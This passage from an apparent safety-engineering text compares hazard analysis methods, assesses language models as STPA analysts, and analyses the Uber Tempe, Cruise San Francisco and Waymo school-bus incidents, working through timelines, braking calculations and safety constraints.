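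Sulaman and colleagues concluded that FMEA and STPA gave similar results. They also found that the STPA analysis described causes in more detail, especially communication errors such as a delayed signal. This helps engineers because a specific cause is easier to design against than "software defect", which appears repeatedly in the FMEA.

But the study's design doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst. Sulaman, who did the STPA analysis, had at most five years' experience in the field, while Beer, who did the FMEA, had 20 years' experience in industry. Beer might also have thought of the attacker if he had used STPA. Alternatively, STPA may have helped a less experienced analyst keep up with an expert, which would be evidence in the method's favor.

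### No list of true hazards

A hazard that both analysts miss does not appear in a comparison of their lists. Neither the FMEA nor the STPA analysis contained a hazard that Sulaman and colleagues classed as human error. They suggest that the system involves little human input. Yet it relies on a driver to respond to warnings, and a driver who gets used to the automatic brake may stop watching the road. (Statisticians can estimate what two lists both miss from their overlap, but only under strong assumptions.)

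Later accidents are one substitute for the unknown set $T$, because they reveal hazards that certainly exist, but they are incomplete because a rare and catastrophic hazard may not have caused an accident yet. The accidents must also be kept secret from the analysts, as in the EPRI comparison, so that hindsight doesn't influence their analyses.

Many of the people who compared the methods had an interest in the result. Leveson and Thomas helped write the spacecraft and air traffic studies. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe another comparison, in which Leveson and colleagues found that STPA identified hazards in an aircraft's wheel brakes that the aviation industry's standard process had missed. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's own research group included a developer of STPA software, and they expected STPA to win, but they kept their hypotheses from the students, which reduces the risk of bias.

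Whoever compares two lists has to make many decisions about which entries match and which are too trivial to count. Someone who favours one method may make them differently from a sceptic, although an interest in the result doesn't make it wrong.

In a better test, several analysts would apply each method to the same system without being told about a set of accidents that had already happened. Judges who did not know which method had produced each list of hazards would then check the lists for those accidents. The researchers would also need to record the length of each list and the number of wrong entries, since a long enough list would contain almost any accident.

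Using several analysts per method would also show how much results differ between people using the same method. The student experiment could not measure this because only one group applied each method to each system, and the collision-avoidance study had only one analyst per method. Without this measurement, nobody can tell whether choosing a better method matters more than choosing a better analyst or hiring a second one.

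### Language models as analysts

Language models make it easy to repeat an analysis, and STPA suits them because its steps are fixed. The analysis also quickly becomes a lot of work for people. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that a system with only 20 commands can have 80 unsafe control actions (four per command) and 320 loss scenarios (four per unsafe control action).

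Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the losses, the hazards and a picture of the control structure, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions or loss scenarios at a time. An engineer accepted or rejected each one, and the team reported high accuracy. In earlier studies, Diemert and Weber judged less than half of a model's output correct, and Qi and colleagues found the results unreliable unless people intervened. All of these results are too old to show how accurate the models of late 2026 are.

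The measurement method is a more lasting problem, because an engineer who accepts or rejects entries checks whether they are valid but does not measure how many are missing. If a system has 80 unsafe control actions and a model lists 50 valid ones, the model scores 100% but misses 30. The standard for validity was also low. Raeisdanaei and colleagues counted an entry as incorrect if it was unrelated to the system or its environment, or if the model had made something up, so a trivial entry could pass.

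Raeisdanaei and colleagues hope a model can help engineers overcome confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. This is plausible, because a model may suggest something the engineer would never have considered. But the engineer still decides which suggestions to keep, and someone who has never thought of cars on ferries might reject a warning about them as irrelevant.

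The software in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* prevents some omissions by creating a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot or give a reason why it does not apply. As with Thomas's tables, this covers only the controllers and commands on the list, which the model itself draws up.

The researchers ran the tool with models from five companies and obtained between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Each command has four slots for unsafe control actions, so 45 require at least 12 commands and 183 require at least 46. Differences between the systems may explain some of this range. But a model can also raise the total by dividing one command into several, so a higher total does not mean that it missed fewer hazards.

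Comparing the models' lists raises the same problem as comparing the FMEA and STPA lists. At first, the tool matched two entries only if their identifiers were identical, so it reported 100% disagreement when models used different names for the same controllers. It now compares the words in the entries, ignoring common ones such as "the". It divides the number of words two entries share by the number of distinct words across both, and counts the entries as a match if the result is above 0.4.

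"The controller opens the doors while the train moves" and "Software commands the doors open before the train has stopped" describe the same hazard, but they share only "doors" and "train" out of nine different words. Their overlap is $2/9\approx0.22$, so the tool would count them as different. When the researchers used another language model to compare meanings, agreement on items such as hazards and constraints rose by 43 to 61 percentage points. Much of the apparent disagreement between models therefore came from wording.

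The researchers also used the tool to analyse its own design. They had previously applied STPA to AI-assisted safety tools in general and derived 29 rules, such as keeping a record of every call to the model. The tool's analysis recovered 26 of these rules with a pair of strong models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 15 with a weaker pair. This suggests that the choice of analyst can make a large difference even when the method stays the same.

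The 29 rules came from the researchers' own analysis rather than from accidents, so they are not a list of true hazards. The prompt also already contained them. Copying from the prompt can't explain everything, because in a separate test the models raised the most hazards specific to AI tools when the prompt contained no rules. The scoring is also rough. A program searched the text for certain word patterns, and its results agreed only weakly with those of a language model used as a judge (kappa of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance). The researchers also report that an earlier jump to full coverage disappeared when they repeated the test under stricter conditions.

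Testing models against real accidents would avoid some of these problems, but hindsight is harder to exclude for a model than for a person. EPRI could choose experts who had not heard of an accident, whereas a model may have been trained on the accident report and later discussions of what the engineers should have noticed. Raeisdanaei and colleagues took their case study from the STPA handbook, which has been public since 2018, so GPT-4o may have been trained on a worked solution. A fair test would need to use accidents that happened after the model's training ended.

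Using several models helps only if they don't all miss the same hazards. Two models that each miss 30% of hazards will together miss 9% if their misses are independent, but 30% if they miss the same ones. The strong pair's 26 rules don't show which case is closer to the truth, because 26 is the combined total for two models from the same company.

Models are likely to miss some of the same hazards because they learn from much of the same text and, in a comparison, receive the same description of the system. If that description leaves something out, a second model will often miss the same hazard as the first, even if a different company trained it.

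## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018: a situation the design did not include

A company can know about a hazard and still leave it out of a design. Uber trained its test drivers to expect people crossing the road away from crosswalks, but did not design its driving software to account for them. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

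The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary.

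### From detection to impact

The car approached at 44–45 mph (about 71 km/h). This is what its software recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Herzberg's classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8–2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
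| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert to the operator, plan to slow gradually |

The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car was already slowing for a planned turn and hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

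The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 110 metres away at first detection, close to the NTSB's figure of 350 feet (107 metres). Fortune (2018) reported the preliminary figure of 1.3 seconds, rather than 1.2, for the recognition of the emergency. The text of the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the first classification as an unknown object, but its table gives "vehicle", as the final report does.

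A more important discrepancy is when the system alerted the operator. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, it did so when it began to suppress braking. The NTSB found that it gave no alert then. The alert came a second later, too late for any driver to react.

### How the omission reached the path prediction

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (its earlier positions) and from a goal that depended on its class. The software normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because the design, according to the NTSB, "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

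The software could still use a pedestrian's measured speed and direction to predict that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her tracking history and treated her as a new object. It therefore predicted that she would stand still or move along the left lane, when she was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

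A rule that pedestrians may cross anywhere would not have been enough, because the software did not recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. Keeping the tracking history would probably have helped, even if the software still misclassified her. Judging from the lane widths, she walked about 3 metres in the first 1.7 seconds after detection, by which point she had just entered the left lane. At that speed, she would reach the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, which is when the software first placed her partly in it.

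A straight-line extrapolation could therefore have predicted the conflict 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 74 metres away. Braking at 2.7 metres per second squared (m/s²) would have stopped the car in that distance. The system was allowed to brake at up to 7 m/s², so no emergency would have arisen.

No sensor or system reported a fault during the trip, so this was the kind of functional insufficiency that ISO 21448 covers. Uber had limited the operating domain by speed, road type and weather, but people could still cross in front of the car within those limits.

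### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. When the software detected one, it suppressed braking for one second. This gave it time to check whether the hazard was real and gave the operator time to take over. Uber wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms, the hazard that SMIRK's developers called ghost braking.

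After that second, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the pause alone would have helped only modestly. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Without the pause, but with the same limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at 30–35 mph (48–56 km/h), because the braking would have taken more than a second to build up. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph (about 35 km/h).

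The NTSB accepted that a brief pause may be technically reasonable in a system under development, where engineers expect false alarms. It objected that the pause, together with the decision not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, removed protection. Uber later dropped both and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe, so the change might still have had side effects at the higher speed.

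### The Volvo's own emergency brake

The Volvo came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake module had no rule for deciding which system's braking command took priority. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked out the priorities with Volvo to make the two systems compatible.

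Volvo simulated the crash with its system active, varying how Herzberg walked in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its model assumed ideal sensors. The car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system was meant to avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians.

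Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, independently repeated the situation on a closed track with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. The NTSB concluded that the Volvo system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

Like the hardware interlocks that AECL left out of the Therac-25, this safeguard did not depend on the software it protected against. It had its own sensors and classification, so it would not have lost track of Herzberg when Uber's software reclassified her.

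### The operator as the last safeguard

With these gaps in prediction and braking, and with the Volvo system off, safety depended on the operator. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2–4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. That estimate may be about a second too low. The NTSB appears to have assumed that braking had to start 2.1 seconds before impact because the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop. But at full braking the car would have stopped within about 21 metres, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds at its original speed, so braking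 could have started as late as 1.1 seconds before impact.

This does not make the operator a good safeguard. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation, especially when it rarely fails. They stop paying close attention, which researchers call automation complacency. The operator in Tempe had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. So failures of the software and the operator are not independent, because the more reliable the software is, the more likely the operator is to be looking away when it fails.

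Uber had also weakened this safeguard. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber reduced the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash, while companies such as Cruise used two. The remaining operator had to record unusual events on a tablet, which meant looking away from the road.

Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Nine lost their jobs and nine received more training. So Uber knew that operators were sometimes distracted, but it kept a design that depended on their attention.

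The company's self-driving unit had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations had that role as well, without experience in safety management. Besides the operator's distraction, the NTSB listed these contributing factors:

- Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, which the agency attributed to an inadequate safety culture
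- Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing

Prosecutors found Uber not criminally liable in 2019, and the company settled the civil case with the victim's family (Ryan, 2024, *What's my role?*).

### Constraints that would have covered the crash

An abstract constraint for this case is "The car must keep a safe distance from any object in its path." Anyone could have written this before the crash. To test it, an engineer needs a minimum distance, such as

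$$d\ge v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2b},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the object, $v$ is the car's speed, $\tau$ is the delay before it brakes, and $b$ is its deceleration. With $v=20$ metres per second, $\tau=1$ second and $b=7$ m/s², the car needs about 49 metres. It was that far from the point of impact about 2.5 seconds beforehand, but Herzberg was still in the next lane, so she was not yet "in its path".

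The constraint therefore has to include objects that are about to enter the car's path. It can't include every object that could enter it, or the car would have to brake for everyone on the sidewalk. So the system has to predict who will step into the road, and Uber's software predicted this incorrectly. A run-time check that relied on the same predictions would have detected no conflict until 1.5 seconds before impact.

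More detailed constraints can address the prediction and the other safeguards:

| Constraint | Reason to write it before the crash | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| The software must allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere | Operators were trained for this | Dummies crossing away from crosswalks on a closed track |
| The software must keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes | Classification is often uncertain | Recorded drives replayed with altered classes |
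| The car must brake hard when a collision is imminent, even if it cannot avoid it | Lower speed makes injuries less severe | Simulated late detections, with a count of false alarms |
| An independent emergency brake must stay active during automated driving | The factory car had one | Dummies on a track with Uber's own detection disabled |
| The car must alert the operator, then stop safely, if she looks away for more than X seconds | Supervisors had caught operators using phones | Staged distractions on a closed track |

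The constraint on pedestrians was the easiest to foresee. Uber's training used motorised dummies to represent people crossing away from crosswalks, so the company already had equipment for testing the software. Operators had also met such pedestrians on public roads, though the NTSB describes these encounters as routine in one passage and occasional in another. Signs beside the crash site told people not to cross there, which suggests that the city expected some to try.

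An analyst who looked only at local accident records might still have rated the hazard as minor. Nobody had recorded a pedestrian injury on that stretch in ten years, and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

The constraint on tracking history would have been harder to think of, because the analyst had to know how the software handled a change in an object's class. But an analyst could ask "what happens if the class is wrong?" before any accident. In STPA, this is a question about errors in the controller's process model.

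Hindsight can also make a constraint too narrow. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) uses the Tempe crash to motivate a requirement that the system classify each new object within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. The paper suggests requiring the correct class in at least four out of five frames if this is too strict.

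Engineers can test both versions on recorded data, but neither rules out a similar crash. A system that classified Herzberg as a vehicle throughout would satisfy the strict version. The relaxed version allows one wrong frame in every five, and in Uber's software each change of class would have erased her tracking history again. As with SMIRK, engineers would still need to test the whole car.

Uber later ran its September 2018 software on the sensor data from the crash. The company said that the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it, early enough to prevent the crash. Engineers could have run a similar test before the crash by replaying earlier encounters with people crossing outside crosswalks and comparing the paths the software predicted with the paths people took. The test cars recorded their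 surroundings continuously, but an analysis cited by Ryan found that Uber was slow to learn from its driving data because there was too much of it.

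## The Cruise crash in San Francisco, 2023: a safety manoeuvre that caused harm

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran over a woman whom another car had thrown into its lane. Like Uber's test car in Tempe, it had responded too late. The robotaxi stopped, but about a twentieth of a second later it drove off again with her underneath, because its designers had programmed it to pull over after many kinds of collision as a safety measure.

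The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had nobody on board. Most public information about the crash comes from two reports that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. In one, the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company had dealt with the authorities, and in the other, the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines and draws safety lessons that neither report tried to draw.

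### Two impacts

The pedestrian was crossing against a red signal and had already passed through the robotaxi's lane when a human-driven Nissan hit her in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled. Times in the table are in seconds from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps onto the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
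| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic makes her stop in the Nissan's lane | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her, and its left front wheel then runs over her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
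| 8.8 | It stops for good after 20 feet (6 metres) | 0 |

The software correctly predicted that the pedestrian would clear the robotaxi's lane in time, so the robotaxi accelerated while she was still crossing. Koopman considers this inconsistent with a California rule requiring drivers to slow down or otherwise protect anyone they approach in a crosswalk.

Nearly five seconds before the second impact, the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan already pointed to a collision. The software did not respond because it checked only whether either of them would cross the robotaxi's own path. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. It finally braked because it detected something in the space ahead.

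Exponent calculated that, to avoid the pedestrian, the robotaxi would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which is when she landed in its lane. Koopman correctly concludes that an immediate response would have prevented the collision, but this leaves the robotaxi no time to detect her.

The case for reacting to the Nissan's collision is stronger. Judging from the recorded speeds, the robotaxi was then about 23 metres from where it later hit her. Even after a half-second delay, braking at 1.6 m/s², much gentler than an emergency stop, would have stopped it in time. Exponent nevertheless writes that the second collision might have been unavoidable even if the robotaxi had reacted to the first. This is hard to reconcile with its own figures, although the unpublished parts of its report may contain a reason.

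Exponent also argues that a human driver would probably have hit her too. But it accepts that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

### Why pulling over was meant to be safe

A minimal risk condition is a state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) defines it as a "low-risk operating condition" that the vehicle adopts automatically, for example when its driving system fails. In practice, the vehicle usually stops somewhere out of the way. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the risk may not be minimal. The industry definition requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, so another option may be safer.

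Cruise had good reasons to want its cars out of traffic. A car stopped in a lane can cause another collision or block an ambulance. Stranded Cruise cars had already obstructed streets and emergency crews, which drew a lot of public criticism. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have influenced the design.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes how the software determined the car's response to a collision. In many cases the car would pull over, and in others it would stay where it was, depending on factors such as who or what else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. After the most serious collisions, the car made an emergency stop. After less serious ones, it looked for a place to stop at the edge of the road and could drive up to 100 feet (30 metres) to get there.

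"If a collision occurs, the car must leave the traffic lane" is a constraint of the "if the hazard occurs, then..." kind. Such constraints often introduce a new command, here "pull over", that can be dangerous in some contexts. An analyst therefore needs to examine that command in the same way as "accelerate" or "open the doors".

In STPA, the command to pull over in San Francisco was an unsafe control action of the "provided" type, written in Thomas's notation as (driving software, provided, pull over, a person is under the vehicle). The analyst can't simply delete the command, because staying put can also be unsafe, for instance on a railway crossing.

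### What the software had wrong

The software's process model differed from reality in at least four ways:

| | In the software | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Place of impact | Side of the car | Front of the car |
| Pedestrian's position | Not tracked | Under the car |
| Car's position | Not at an acceptable stopping place | Already in the outermost lane |
| Reason the wheels turned at different speeds | Fault in the car | A wheel was spinning against her leg |

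The error about where the car hit the pedestrian came from the lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Just before the impact, the lidar could detect only one of her legs, which was raised and bent towards the next lane. The software therefore located her at the side of the car and triggered the milder response, pulling over.

The car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software searched for another place to stop. Exponent calls the software's classification of the collision as a side impact the root cause, and the map error a contributing factor. In a fault tree, both would probably go under an AND gate. Classifying the collision as frontal would have triggered an emergency stop. With a correct map, the car would apparently have stayed where it was because of its lane position, not because the software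 had detected a person underneath.

The software had also failed to classify the woman consistently as a pedestrian, but this did not affect the pull-over. After a collision, it treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a possible person. So the design allowed a car to drive away by itself after hitting a possible person, as long as the impact seemed to be at the side. Koopman calls this a poor approach to safety. Someone hit by the side of a car can also fall under its wheels, so the rule could have caused harm even if the software had located the impact correctly.

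There was other evidence that something was wrong. The anti-lock brakes activated as the wheel ran over her, 1.6 seconds before the car moved off. This alone would have been ambiguous, because they also activate in ordinary hard braking. A side camera also showed her feet and lower legs until the car finally stopped, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never tracked them.

The dragging ended because of the last error in the table. According to Luu, who published detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the car stopped because its systems mistakenly attributed the difference in wheel speeds to a failed sensor. Otherwise it might have continued for the full 100 feet.

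Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman therefore treats it as a case of functional insufficiency, the kind of problem that ISO 21448 covers. (One could call the mislabelled map a fault, but repairing it would have left the dangerous rule in place.)

### A constraint the software could enforce

Let $u$ mean that a person is under the car and $p$ that the car is pulling over after a collision. Inverting the hazard gives

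$$\mathbf{G}(u\rightarrow\neg p).$$

The software can't test this directly, because it doesn't know $u$. If it substitutes "a person has been detected under the car", an undetected person does not stop the car from moving. A safer version puts the burden of proof on moving:

$$\mathbf{G}(p\rightarrow k),$$

where $k$ means that someone or something has confirmed that nobody is under the car. As long as the confirmation is reliable, the second formula guarantees the first. It also determines what happens when the sensors provide no clear answer, which is that the car stays where it is. Thomas gave the train doors a similar default when he recommended that a failed platform sensor should indicate "not aligned".

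A remote operator could provide the confirmation. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, argues that waiting for an operator could have prevented the dragging. The wait would have been short, because Cruise's remote assistance centre connected within about five seconds of the impact, while the car was still pulling over.

This would have worked only if the operator had understood the situation. One operator reportedly saw the woman on the bonnet and heard the bumps, although Quinn Emanuel could not interview the operators to verify this. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team still classed it as a minor collision. More than six hours passed before an engineer told colleagues in the company's incident channel that the car had moved with her underneath. A constraint that relies on human confirmation therefore also needs rules for what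 operators must check and whom they must tell.

### An "insane hypothetical"

The day after the crash, Cruise staff met the DMV. In messages that Luu transcribes, a company lawyer complained after the meeting that the regulators seemed to expect the car to predict another driver's hit-and-run and brake for it. A vice president for government affairs replied that the regulators "tend to ask insane hypotheticals", and the lawyer agreed.

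The messages don't show that Cruise's engineers had considered the dragging and dismissed it as implausible. Neither person in the exchange was an engineer rating hazards, and they were discussing the Nissan's collision rather than the pull-over. The lawyer wrote that her bigger concern was that no regulator had really noticed the second movement.

People can easily dismiss a scenario described in detail, even the day after it has happened. In this crash, a pedestrian stopped in the wrong lane, a driver hit her without braking, she was thrown over the car, and she landed in front of a robotaxi with an error in its map. Each detail makes the story less likely. But the hazard is only that the car moves while a person is under it, which can happen in many other ways. For example, a cyclist might fall or someone might trip in front of a waiting car.

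If these routes are rare and separate, their probabilities roughly add up. For example, 50 routes that each occur once in 500 million miles together occur about once in 10 million miles. An analyst who looks at them one at a time could still reject all 50 as far-fetched. It is therefore safer to judge the plausibility of the hazardous state than of any single route to it. Koopman makes the related point that developers' views of which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

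### How rare is extremely rare?

Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked on 3 October whether the fleet should stop driving until they had a fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided against stopping, citing the cars' overall safety record. The chief executive reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event and an "edge case".

In its recall report, Cruise estimated that the same software could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It based the estimate on past driving data and simulations, but has not published the calculation.

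Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total when the crash happened. If such collisions occur at random, once every $M$ miles on average, the probability of at least one in $m$ miles is

$$1-e^{-m/M}.$$

With $m$ at five million, this is 39% at the upper end of Cruise's estimate and 5% at the lower end, so the crash was either fairly unsurprising or quite bad luck. Cruise also wanted to expand, and a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would have between 5 and 50 such collisions annually.

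The rarity of such harm still matters, because pulling over presumably prevents some collisions, and a company could reasonably accept a rare harm to avoid a more common one. But Cruise has not published an estimate of that benefit, and a short wait for confirmation before pulling over would have kept most of it.

Cruise defended itself by calling the scenario unforeseeable. Koopman replies that this doesn't change the fact that it happened and won't prevent similar crashes. Other people will keep causing dangerous situations around robotaxis, and the cars have to respond reasonably to nearly all of them. He thinks Cruise should have stopped the fleet after such a serious event.

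### The recall

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. One reason it gave was that the company had not disclosed the dragging. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* reports that the chief executive resigned and the company laid off 24% of its staff.

In November, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) estimates that 100% had the defect, since every car ran the same collision detection software. According to the report, the problem arises in collisions with a pedestrian who is low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise said that with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October.

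The recall report does not explain how the new software determines when a car should stay put. Cruise may have programmed it to recognise this kind of impact, which would fix one loss scenario. Or it may have required better evidence before a car moves, which would also cover scenarios that nobody has thought of. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2023), Cruise said it wanted "to make these events even rarer", which is consistent with either change.

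### What Cruise's analysts may have missed

Cruise has not published its hazard analysis, so any claim about what the analysis left out is an inference from the design. Quinn Emanuel excluded the safety of the cars and the company's safety processes from its review, and Exponent excluded Cruise's overall safety systems and culture. Stanford CIS (2024) notes that the public version of Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted. The redactions cover most of the details of how the software matched a response to a collision. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

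The software had an emergency stop to keep the car where it was after hitting a person, which suggests that someone at Cruise knew this was sometimes necessary. If so, the analysts had probably identified the hazard but missed the loss scenario in which the software mistakes a frontal impact for a side impact. Or they may have found this scenario and judged it too unlikely to design for. The published pages don't show which happened.

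## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025–2026: a known constraint that was not enforced

It isn't public whether Cruise's analysts had considered a car moving with a person underneath, but the danger of passing a stopped school bus was already known. Children may cross the road in front of the bus, so American states require drivers to stop when it shows its signals. Legislators had turned this hazard into a safety constraint long before anyone built a robotaxi. Cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, still passed stopped school buses at least two dozen times in Austin, Texas, alone.

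### From one video to a recall

In September 2025, an Atlanta television station aired video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car came out of a side street on the bus's right, stopped, and steered around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off. It drove away past the stop arm, the stop sign that swings out from the bus's left side.

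NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of this one report. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought earlier incidents of the same kind were likely.

On 20 November 2025, the Austin school district sent Waymo a letter listing 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses, about 1.5 a week since the start of the school year (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*, 2025). In one case, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district could count the passes because all 519 of its buses had cameras (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026).

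Waymo explained the cause in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. The software was designed to avoid getting in the way of "priority vehicles", including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, so it drove on to clear the way.

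Let $s$ mean that a stopped school bus is showing its signals, $i$ that the car is impeding a priority vehicle, and $g$ that the car drives on. The software had two rules:

$$s\rightarrow\neg g\qquad\text{and}\qquad i\rightarrow g.$$

The two rules contradict each other whenever $s$ and $i$ are both true. The feature behind the second rule was older than the August release, but Waymo says it caused no trouble at school buses until the new predictions made the software register $i$ there. A context table like the one for the train doors would have shown the conflict if it had included both variables. Waymo's update gives priority to staying stopped, so the second rule becomes $(i\land\neg s)\rightarrow g$.

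Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November. The district complained that five of the 19 passes came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo had reassured it about the software. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, so the five passes are weaker evidence against the fix than they seem.

That excuse does not apply to a pass on 1 December. The district said the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 passes, five more than eight weeks earlier. That was a lower rate than before, but the period included the Christmas holidays.

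### A question to a remote assistant

One of the later passes happened just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. In clear weather, a bus was picking up students on an undivided street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. A Waymo car with nobody on board was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop.

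Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

The control loop has these connections:

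| From | To | What passes between them | On 12 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | Car's sensors | Lights and stop arms | Lights flashing, arms out |
| Driving software | Brakes and motor | Stop or go | Stop |
| Driving software | Remote assistant | Request for help | Question about the signals |
| Remote assistant | Driving software | Answer | "No" |
| Driving software | Brakes and motor | Stop or go | Go, with the arms still out |

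The industry definition that the NTSB cites treats remote assistance as information or advice. Under that definition, the assistant supplies feedback and the software remains the controller. But in practice the assistant's "No" worked like permission to go, because the car was stopped when the answer arrived and drove on afterwards.

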